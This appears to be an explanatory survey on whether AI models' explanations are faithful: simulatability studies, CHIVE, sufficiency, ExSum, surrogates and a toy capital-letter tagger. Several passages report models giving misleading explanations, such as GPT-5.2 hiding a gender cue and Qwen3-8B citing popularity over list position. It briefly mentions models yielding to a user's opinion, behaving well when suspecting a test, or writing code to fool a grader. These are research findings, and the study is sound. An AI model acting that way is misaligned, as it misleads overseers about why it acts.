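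In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages, after showing it an explanation of the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most important word changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and 0.6 points. Quoting the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18.4 to 24.0. Having a language model rewrite the highlighted evidence raised it by at most 2.4 points, so fluency didn't help much here either.

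When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict a different model, much of the benefit remained. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the task, not about Llama 3.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposed a measure that also allows for how well the observer was already doing. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ is the accuracy with them, then

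Normalized Simulatability Gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose an observer predicts 80 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, so the explanations closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. An improvement from 50 to 56 gives a gain of only 0.12. If explanations mislead the observer more often than they help, the gain is negative.

Mayne and colleagues wanted a replacement for tests with planted hints, because recent models rarely follow the hints. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make two-way decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. They assembled 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Taking both cases from existing data avoided the medically inconsistent patients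 that automatic edits sometimes produce. Five language models then predicted each model's decision on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

On average, explanations from each of the 18 models raised prediction accuracy. The increases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalized gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining gap can't be closed because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8%, and the measured gain was 35.6%.

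The averages don't show that, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

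Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, even though the second model had no access to the first model's reasoning. Perhaps the two models decide in similar ways, so that an explanation by one is partly true of the other. Otherwise, most of the help came from general knowledge about how such decisions are usually made.

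### CHIVE: measuring what an edit does

Tables of patients make it easy to find similar cases, but conversations with a chatbot have no fixed list of features. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in such conversations and measures what causes it. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
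2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the first model answers another 30 times and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In 26 of 30 answers in one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min", which weren't the limits of the range. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The names don't affect what the code does, so relying on them is much like relying on capital letters.

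In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 answers, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the cause. Moving the show to the bottom reduced this to 4 of 30. An observer who believed the reasoning would have expected no change.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a description of the edit and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations:

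- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes each activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

On 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, Opus 4.8 scored an AUROC of 0.814 using the conversation alone, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the tools, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 did not improve with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

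The tools nearly always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but the observer could already see both in the conversation. The observer needed the link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder made explicit for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

The autoencoder's output also made the observer more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. This lowered the observer's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one example, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because the name was a default setting for an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

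Karvonen and colleagues note limits on what this result shows about such tools. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so predicting its effect is a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviour CHIVE found was fairly simple, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Auditors also often use the tools to learn what a model represented at some point, which can be valuable even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit.

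The tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide something, where a suspicious concept often appeared in the activations but not in the text. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where a good reader can find it without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment. They don't know how high a score is achievable without running it. They recommend treating causal claims based on activation-reading tools as only suggestive.

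They then trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions about whether an edit would change its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. Both also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included, but the larger model still identified only 11% of the cases in which a user's stated opinion had changed its answer.

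None of these results required self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations have a small advantage.

The two groups also disagree about how much explanations help. In the CHIVE tests, the untrained models' explanations did not help observers. After training on CHIVE's explanations, the models wrote confident, specific accounts that helped weak observers but misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ, since Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on a short list of features. CHIVE also selects unexpected behaviour, where the usual reasons for an answer are most likely to be wrong.

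### Does good prediction show faithfulness?

It is tempting to treat an explanation that improves prediction as a faithful one. The argument would be:

1. A faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model.
2. This explanation helps an observer predict the model.
3. So this explanation is faithful.

An unfaithful explanation might also help an observer predict the model, so this help doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Mills and colleagues claim only that a faithful and complete explanation must allow accurate prediction.

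The explanation "It tags capitalised words" is false for the invented tagger that uses only a list of names and ignores capitals, but it can still help an observer predict that tagger's output. Suppose the tagger receives 1,000 words of edited news. Of these, 100 are capitalised names on the list, 30 are ordinary words capitalised because they open a sentence, and 870 are in lower case and not on the list. An observer who knows only that most words go untagged would predict "no tag" every time and be right about 900 words. With the explanation, the observer would be right about 970. The normalized gain is 0.07/0.10, or 0.70, nearly twice the best average for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested.

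The gain also depends on what the observer already knew. Someone who knew that the model looks for names would have predicted all 1,000 words correctly, so the explanation could only have lowered their accuracy.

On the 30 words that are either capitalized or on the list of names, but not both, the false explanation predicts the wrong output every time. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if the test includes many inputs on which rival explanations disagree.

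The first premise also has exceptions. Mills and colleagues point out that an explanation could copy the model's weights, which would allow perfect prediction but give almost no understanding. A person would have to run the copy to make those predictions.

A much simpler explanation can have a milder form of the same problem. The toy tagger's formula describes the tagger exactly, but anyone using it has to judge three cues and add up their weights for every word. "It tags every capitalised word and nothing else" leaves out two of the cues, yet it is nearly as accurate on ordinary news and much quicker to apply. People with limited time might well predict the tagger better with this less faithful explanation.

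In the CHIVE results, the same explanations helped some observers and misled others, so simulatability depends partly on the observer. That is appropriate for judging usefulness, but it makes simulatability an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because whether an explanation accurately describes a model can't depend on who reads it.

When an explanation doesn't help an observer predict the model, it may be wrong, repeat what the observer already knew, or be too hard to apply. An auditor can often tell which by having a program apply the explanation. For a tagger explained as "it tags capitalised words", this takes a line or two of code. If the program predicts the tagger well but people given the same explanation do not, the explanation fits the tagger's behaviour on those inputs and people have trouble applying it.

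## Whether an explanation holds where the feature is absent

The explanation "it tags capitalised words" lets an observer predict the toy tagger's output almost perfectly on edited news. On a speech transcript without capitals, the same explanation would lead the observer to expect no tags, but the same tagger would still produce some.

### Three things that can fail

Moving a tagger from newspapers to transcripts can cause three failures, each of which can happen without the other two. The old explanation may no longer predict the tagger's output, the method that produced it may no longer give faithful explanations on the transcripts, or the tagger may no longer find names.

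The invented tagger that uses only capitals is useless in lower-case text, where it tags nothing. But the explanation "it tags a word if and only if the word has a capital" is still exactly right there, and the method of editing the case of single words would still show that the tagger uses only capitals.

A different tagger might use capitals whenever a text has them, and otherwise use spelling and context effectively. It would still find names in a transcript without capitals. An attribution calculated on that transcript could correctly show that the tagger used spelling and context, and only the earlier statement about capitals would be wrong.

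An explanation method can also fail when the explanation itself still holds. Suppose a neural tagger behaves like the one that uses only the list of names, so "it tags words on the list" is true with or without capital letters. A method that describes the network's activations with patterns learned from capitalised text could still fail on lower-case text, which may produce activations that those patterns don't capture.

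A fall in a model's accuracy is not evidence against an explanation of the model. The tagger of Mayhew and colleagues dropped from 92 to 34 on lower-case news, as the explanation "it relies on capitals" predicted.

### The toy tagger in lower case

Statements are usually scored by counting how often they agree with the model, but a statement can score well this way and still fail completely. One example is the rule that the toy tagger tags a word if and only if it is capitalised. Suppose an ordinary text of 1,000 words has 100 capitalised words, and 9 of its lower-case words are known names in a helpful context. Suppose the whole text is then changed to lower case, and 60 of the 100 formerly capitalised words also have both of the other cues.

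| | Ordinary text | Same text in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Words the tagger tags | 109 | 69 |
| Words the rule says it will tag | 100 | 0 |
| Agreement between rule and tagger | 99.1% | 93.1% |
| Tagged words that the rule predicts | 100 of 109 | 0 of 69 |
| Agreement from always guessing "no tag" | 89.1% | 93.1% |

In lower-case text, the rule predicts none of the 69 tags, so its 93.1% agreement is no better than guessing "no tag" every time. On ordinary text, it closes 92% of the gap between that guess and perfect prediction.

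A slightly longer explanation is right about all 1,000 words in both versions: "It tags every capitalised word, and it tags a lower-case word only if the word is a known name in a helpful context." The second half, which describes the tagger's fallback behaviour, improves agreement on ordinary text by only 0.9 points, so anyone who tests explanations there and prefers short ones will probably drop it. If the sample contained none of those nine words, the second half would not improve agreement.

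An explanation of a model that depends on one surface feature therefore needs to state which inputs it covers, and to describe the fallback if people will use the model on other inputs. The most reliable way to find the fallback is to remove the feature and observe what the model does. Comparing the 60 words that keep their tags with the 40 that lose them would show that a lower-case word needs both cues. Inferring the fallback from activations looks less promising, since in the CHIVE experiments, tools that read activations did not help observers predict the effects of edits.

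A real network's behavior when the feature is absent may not follow a simple rule, and it can differ between taggers of the same published design. The experiments on feature strength also showed that if two cues always agree in the training data, the data do not determine which cue a model will follow when they conflict.

### Why sufficiency depends on the inputs

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, proved a general version of this point. Their theorem is about sufficiency. We can test a highlight for it by comparing the model's output with its outputs on other inputs that contain the same highlighted words. Nguyen and colleagues extend the idea to explanations of any kind, including written ones, by using all the inputs that could have the same explanation. In symbols, an explanation e of the model's output y on an input x is sufficient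 if

p(y | x) = average of p(y | x′) over the inputs x′ that could have the explanation e,

where each x′ counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

Nguyen and colleagues show that an explanation can be sufficient in one distribution of inputs and insufficient in another. The theorem requires only that the model's output varies across the inputs that share the explanation.

Whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on how often each input occurs, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. Suppose two inputs share an explanation but the model gives them different outputs. If only the first input occurs, the average output equals the output for that input, so the explanation is sufficient. If both occur equally often, the average falls between the two outputs and matches neither, so the explanation is insufficient.

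Suppose the only explanation given for the toy tagger's decision is that the word has no capital. In the ordinary text, this explanation applies to 900 words, and the tagger tags 9 of them (1%). In the lower-case version, it applies to 1,000 words, and the tagger tags 69 (6.9%). If the tagger had left those 9 words in the ordinary text untagged, the explanation would be perfectly sufficient for its decisions there, but still insufficient in the lower-case version.

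The tagger tags every capitalised word, so the explanation "it has a capital" does not meet the theorem's condition and is sufficient for the tag in any text. But it is not useful for a transcript with no capitals, because it never applies there. Sufficiency concerns only the inputs that an explanation fits, so someone also has to check how many inputs it fits.

Some definitions of a sufficient explanation take the data distribution into account. Wang et al. (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, look for a set of features that makes it very likely, under that distribution, that the model would behave similarly if it saw all the features. *Necessary or Sufficient?* instead fixes the context, keeping one field and removing only the other information that can change. It also compares 13 prompt formats before choosing one that gave more stable explanations, so its results describe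 explanations in that format.

### Letting the model imagine the other inputs

For a written explanation, it isn't obvious which other inputs could have the same one. Nguyen and colleagues let the language model decide. Their test, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
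3. It answers the original question about each alternative.
4. The researchers compare the distribution of these answers with that of the original answer.

If a model rates a patient as high-risk and gives an irregular heartbeat as the reason, it should also give a high-risk rating to the other patients it generates to fit that explanation.

The explanations were generally insufficient, even though the test favours the model by letting it choose the alternatives. The scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy and how uncertain its output was. They agreed with the results of tests that plant a particular cue, in cases where both kinds of test apply. The researchers could also use the model's activations at the final token to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest, which might let developers flag the worst ones with little computation.

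Unlike planting a hint, this test doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand what the explanation might leave out. But it could easily miss a dependence on capital letters. Suppose a language model tags "Paris" and explains that Paris is the capital of France. Asked for other inputs that fit this explanation, it would presumably write sentences with "Paris" capitalized and then tag the name in all of them. The explanation would pass even if the model missed the name in every lowercase transcript. A good score covers only the inputs the model writes, which may not include the ones it will receive.

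Another approach is to specify the class of inputs in the explanation itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to describe their own behaviour consistently, uses the example of a model that says it will refuse requests involving cultural discrimination. The paper treats this claim as meaningful only if it predicts how the model responds to actual requests of that kind, which anyone can check by collecting some. For a name tagger, the equivalent would be a claim about lower-case transcripts, tested on such transcripts.

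### Coverage and validity

People often form general beliefs about a model from a few explanations of single inputs. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP attribution of 0.48, far above the other words, and "for" had −0.02. A reader could easily conclude from this one example that the model gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores words like "for".

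Their framework, ExSum, turns such a belief into a rule with two parts, a condition that picks out words and a range in which the attributions of those words should fall. Two measures then describe how good the rule is:

coverage = share of all words that meet the condition

validity = share of those words whose attributions fall in the range.

The belief about positive words becomes the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. This rule covers 1.6% of words but holds for only 3.1% of those, so generalising from one sentence was almost always wrong. The belief about words like "for" did better, but more than a third of those words had attributions outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

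Making a rule less specific can always raise its validity. If the range for positive words starts at −0.01 instead of 0.48, validity rises to 90.4%, but the rule then means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict. ExSum therefore includes a third measure, sharpness, roughly the probability that a randomly chosen word's attribution would fall outside the range. Widening the range lowers sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%.

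The same measures also apply to claims about a model's output, and they show exactly what goes wrong when the toy tagger's text has no capitals.

| Rule | Coverage, ordinary text | Validity, ordinary text | Coverage, lower case | Validity, lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word with a capital gets a tag | 10% | 100% | 0% | No words to test |
| A word without a capital gets no tag | 90% | 99.0% | 100% | 93.1% |
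| A lower-case word with both other cues gets a tag | 0.9% | 100% | 6.9% | 100% |

On lower-case text, the first rule remains true, but its coverage falls to zero. An auditor can discover this by counting the capitals in the new text, without running the tagger or labelling any names. The second rule needs to be tested on lower-case text, because its coverage rises there while its validity falls.

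ExSum also lets one rule take precedence over another where both apply, which is a convenient way to describe fallback behaviour. If the third rule takes precedence over the second, the three together cover every word in both texts and are always right.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah build their rules on one set of sentences and measure them on another, which guards against rules that fit only the examples someone read. But both sets come from the same collection, so the figures would need to be measured again on product reviews, or on the same sentences in lower case.

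### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

Attribution methods may also work less well on text that differs from the training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected this in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained BERT on each of six collections of reviews and tested each model on its own collection and two others. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for five attribution methods, rescaling both measures so that higher is better.

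In many cases the scores went up, but so did the scores for words chosen at random, as the results for the model trained on Yelp reviews show. In the table, scaled attention multiplies each word's attention by a gradient, and DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input.

| Test text | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random words | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
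|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (same as training) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Long film reviews | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness rises from 0.16 in domain to 0.21 and 0.23 out of domain, but its lead over random words is 0.04 in all three cases. The whole rise therefore comes from the model's greater sensitivity to losing any words, and is not evidence that DeepLift is more faithful out of domain. For scaled attention on single sentences, sufficiency rises by 0.13 while the lead over random words falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

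Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend using a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random words there. Several methods did not. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of groceries, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. *ICE* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a gradient method chose words that did worse than random ones in every trial.

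Comparing with the random baseline also changes the answer to the original question. Scaled attention was the best method throughout. Its lead over random words in sufficiency grew in six of the 12 moves to a new collection, shrank in five and stayed the same in one, though several of these changes were only 0.01 or 0.02. On this evidence, a good attribution method does not generally become less faithful when the subject of the reviews changes.

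That is reassuring about the method, but the experiment is a weak test of whether an explanation holds where the feature is absent. It didn't remove any feature that a model depended on. Film and restaurant reviews share most of the words that express praise or complaint, so the models could keep using the same cues.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested models that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. In nine of 12 moves to a different dataset, one such system did not differ significantly in accuracy from a similar network that read the full text. But two systems can match because both work badly. After training on long film reviews, the full-text network scored an F1 of only 41.0 on Yelp, and the word-selecting system scored 47.2.

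### Surrogates that survive a change

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates a complicated one and serves as its explanation. People usually choose the surrogate that agrees best with the original model on the available data. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, point out that a surrogate can agree perfectly and still name the wrong feature. If two features always have the same sign, a surrogate that checks whether the second is positive always matches a model that checks the first. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, that surrogate agrees with the model only half the time.

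Lakkaraju and colleagues instead choose the surrogate with the smallest error in the worst case:

best surrogate = the E that minimises the largest average error of E over all allowed shifts in the inputs.

An allowed shift changes a few features by a limited amount. The exact calculation can be intractable, so in practice ROPE finds the most damaging change to each input separately and minimises the average of those errors. This average is at least as large as the error the method is meant to limit.

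Bounding the average of those worst-case errors helps measure reliance. If the average is at most ε, then changing any single feature within the allowed range changes the surrogate's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary agreement between the surrogate and the model does not guarantee this.

We can apply the idea to the toy tagger by letting each word's letter case change. In the ordinary text, the rule "it tags a word if and only if it is capitalised" is wrong about nine words. In the worst case, it is also wrong about the 60 capitalised words that would keep their tags in lower case, which makes 69 errors in 1,000. The longer rule, which includes the fallback, makes none. Including the fallback now avoids 69 errors instead of nine, which is a much stronger reason to keep it during the search.

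Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method, ROPE, on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, with shifts such as moving from one county's patients to another's. ROPE's surrogates were substantially more robust to these shifts than explanations from LIME, SHAP and an earlier rule-based method, and they agreed with the model at least as well on the original data. In another experiment, the original models were simple enough to read, and the surrogates ROPE built on shifted data resembled those models much more closely than the other explanations did.

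The method protects only against changes the analyst has allowed for. For example, if letter case is removed from a sentence before its words are given to the surrogate, no shift in the surrogate's inputs can represent the loss of capitals. The analyst has to include capitals among the features, but doesn't need to know that they matter.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test explanations by turning them into predictors. If an explanation gives the amount each feature adds to the output, the sum of those amounts should match the model's output on inputs that were not used to create the explanation. They score each explanation by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictor reproduces, where 1 is perfect.

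Some explanations already consist of a curve for each feature. A partial dependence curve, for example, gives the model's average output when one feature is set to each possible value and the others stay as they are in the data. SHAP instead gives separate numbers for every input, so Selbæk and Hammer group each feature's values into 20 bins and average the attributions in each bin. They then add the curves and fit only the overall level, so the predictor can't make up for a bad explanation.

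They prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible summary of this additive kind when the features are independent. In their experiments, SHAP did slightly worse than these curves on independent features but did best on real data with dependent features. The test also exposed problems with other measures. Infidelity failed to detect an explanation they had scrambled, and measures that favour simple explanations gave damaged ones better scores than intact ones.

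SHAP's lead depends on relationships between features, so it might disappear when those relationships change, as the two kinds of Shapley value for the toy tagger illustrate. In the sample where half the words are capitalised names on the list and the rest are neither capitalised nor on the list, the average score is 1. The interventional version attributes a change of 3 up or down from that average to the capital and 1 to the list, while the observational version attributes 2 to each.

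| Word | Tagger's score | Rebuilt from interventional values | Rebuilt from observational values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "again" | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| "Yesterday" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "paris" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both explanations would have an R² of 1 on any new text from the same source, which contains only words like "Paris" and "again". In lower case, the observational version predicts a tag for "paris", but the tagger doesn't give it one. Held-out data help detect explanations that fit a particular sample too closely, but they can't reveal this kind of error if the feature and those that accompany it still occur together. An auditor can also score the rebuilt predictor on lower-case text, since it works for any combination of features.

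### When a dictionary of features is out of date

Explanations based on activations have a further problem, because the tool that reads them has its own training data. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, takes its features from a dictionary of directions learned from earlier activations. A transcoder is similar but reproduces what a network component does to its input. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new kinds of text make the model use different directions, which the old dictionary represents badly.

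They measure the mismatch as

faithfulness gap = ‖P_new − P_dictionary‖,

where each P is a matrix that projects activations onto a limited number of directions. P_new uses the directions in which activations are largest on the new text, and P_dictionary uses the dictionary's main directions. The gap is zero when the two sets span the same space. Lim and colleagues prove that a larger gap means the dictionary must lose more of the activation than the best set of directions would.

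Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then adjusts it to reproduce the new activations. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled activations and less than three seconds for the two smaller models. The table gives the normalised fall in the model's output when they removed the 32 most important features; a larger fall is better. The first four rows use transcoders and the last uses a sparse autoencoder.

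| Model and text | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, web text from after its training | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts meant to cause hallucinations | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts meant to cause hallucinations | 0.789 | 0.794 |

Adapting the dictionary helped a lot in the two small models, often more than training a new one on the new text, but the gain for the larger Llama model was tiny. These figures compare two dictionaries on the same text. They show that the original dictionary was not the best available for the new text, but they don't measure how much worse it did there than on its original text.

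The gap was also an unreliable guide to faithfulness. On the prompts meant to cause hallucinations, rotating GPT-2's dictionary without the second step reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the score in the table fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Matching the new directions is not enough if the individual features no longer correspond to what the model does.

An old label may stop fitting a feature even when the adapted dictionary works. The adaptation leaves each feature active on the same inputs and to the same degree, but changes the direction it represents. When GPT-2 had to predict the word "American", the same three features pointed away from nationality words under the original dictionary and towards them under the adapted one. So a researcher who had labelled a feature "capitalised name" on newspaper text would need to check the label again on transcripts.

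### Detectors that learn different cues

It can be hard to tell which of the three things has failed, as with detectors of machine-generated text. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on measurable properties of a document, such as its length, punctuation and number of grammatical mistakes. They used two public collections, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and the more varied COLING. Measured with SHAP, the most influential properties differed markedly between the two collections.

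| Classifier | F1, trained and tested on PAN CLEF | F1, trained on PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | F1, trained and tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, falls from 96.94 to 67.23. Pudasaini and colleagues read this as a sign that it learned cues peculiar to its training data, but they add that COLING may simply be harder. The last column supports that possibility. The support vector machine and logistic regression lose about 20 points when they move to COLING, but they do about as well there as versions trained on COLING itself. Only the two classifiers built from decision trees would have done much better if trained on COLING.

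Some cues point in opposite directions in the two collections. In PAN CLEF, human texts average 0.66 discourse markers (words such as "however") per document and machine texts average 0.51, but in COLING the averages are 0.38 for human texts and 0.55 for machine texts. If a detector had learned from PAN CLEF to treat these words as a sign of a human author, an explanation that said so could still describe it accurately on COLING, even though the cue would push it towards the wrong answer there.

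A classifier trained on PAN CLEF and one trained on COLING are different models, and a faithful method should explain them differently, so the change in influential features doesn't show that an explanation became false. It does show that the classifiers learned different cues from different training data, which is a good reason to doubt that either set of cues identifies machine authorship in general. To test whether an explanation transfers, someone would have to take one trained detector, write down what SHAP suggests about it on PAN CLEF, and use that to predict its verdicts on COLING.

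### How far an explanation has to reach

An explanation arguably only has to be right about the inputs it claims to cover. Jacovi and Goldberg allow faithfulness to vary between regions of the input, and a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that this variation is hard to avoid. Any explanation too short to fully determine the output can be sufficient for some inputs and not for others. Rejecting explanations for that reason would leave us mostly with copies of the model. Some inputs, such as the masked text that Hase and colleagues criticised, also have outputs that nobody needs explained.

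Others think explanations are valuable mainly for inputs beyond the original ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that many of the faults people hope to find with explanations appear only when the data change, for example when one hospital's model is used at another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretation must hold on such data before we can use it to judge a model.

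Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. "It responds to doctors" and "it responds to men" fit the training data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model is biased. Only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man with another job, could distinguish the two explanations. They also cite a real case in which a feature associated with refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

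The neuron example is persuasive because the two interpretations differ on something we want to know now. It would be wrong to conclude from the training data that the model is biased, even if nobody planned to use it on other data. The same is true of a name tagger if capitals and names always occur together in its training text. So anyone who claims to know what a model uses, and not only what it outputs, needs inputs for which the competing explanations predict different outputs.

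A claim about output alone can acceptably have a limited scope, as long as a reader can tell whether a new text falls within it. For example, a claim can be limited to text with normal capitals, because anyone can check a text's capitals. Limiting it to "data like the training data" isn't acceptable, because most users have never seen that data and wouldn't know which differences matter.

How much an explanation's scope must cover depends on where people will use the model. A newspaper that runs the toy tagger only on its own edited articles doesn't need an account of the fallback, but a company that also runs it on recorded phone calls does. The person who wrote the explanation may not know which kind of user will read it. If they state the scope, the company will at least know that it has something left to test.

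The company can get some use from the test without a full theory of the fallback. Measurements by Derczynski and colleagues support a warning that the Stanford tagger misses nearly all the names in lower-case news, although the researchers did not work out which cues it used there.
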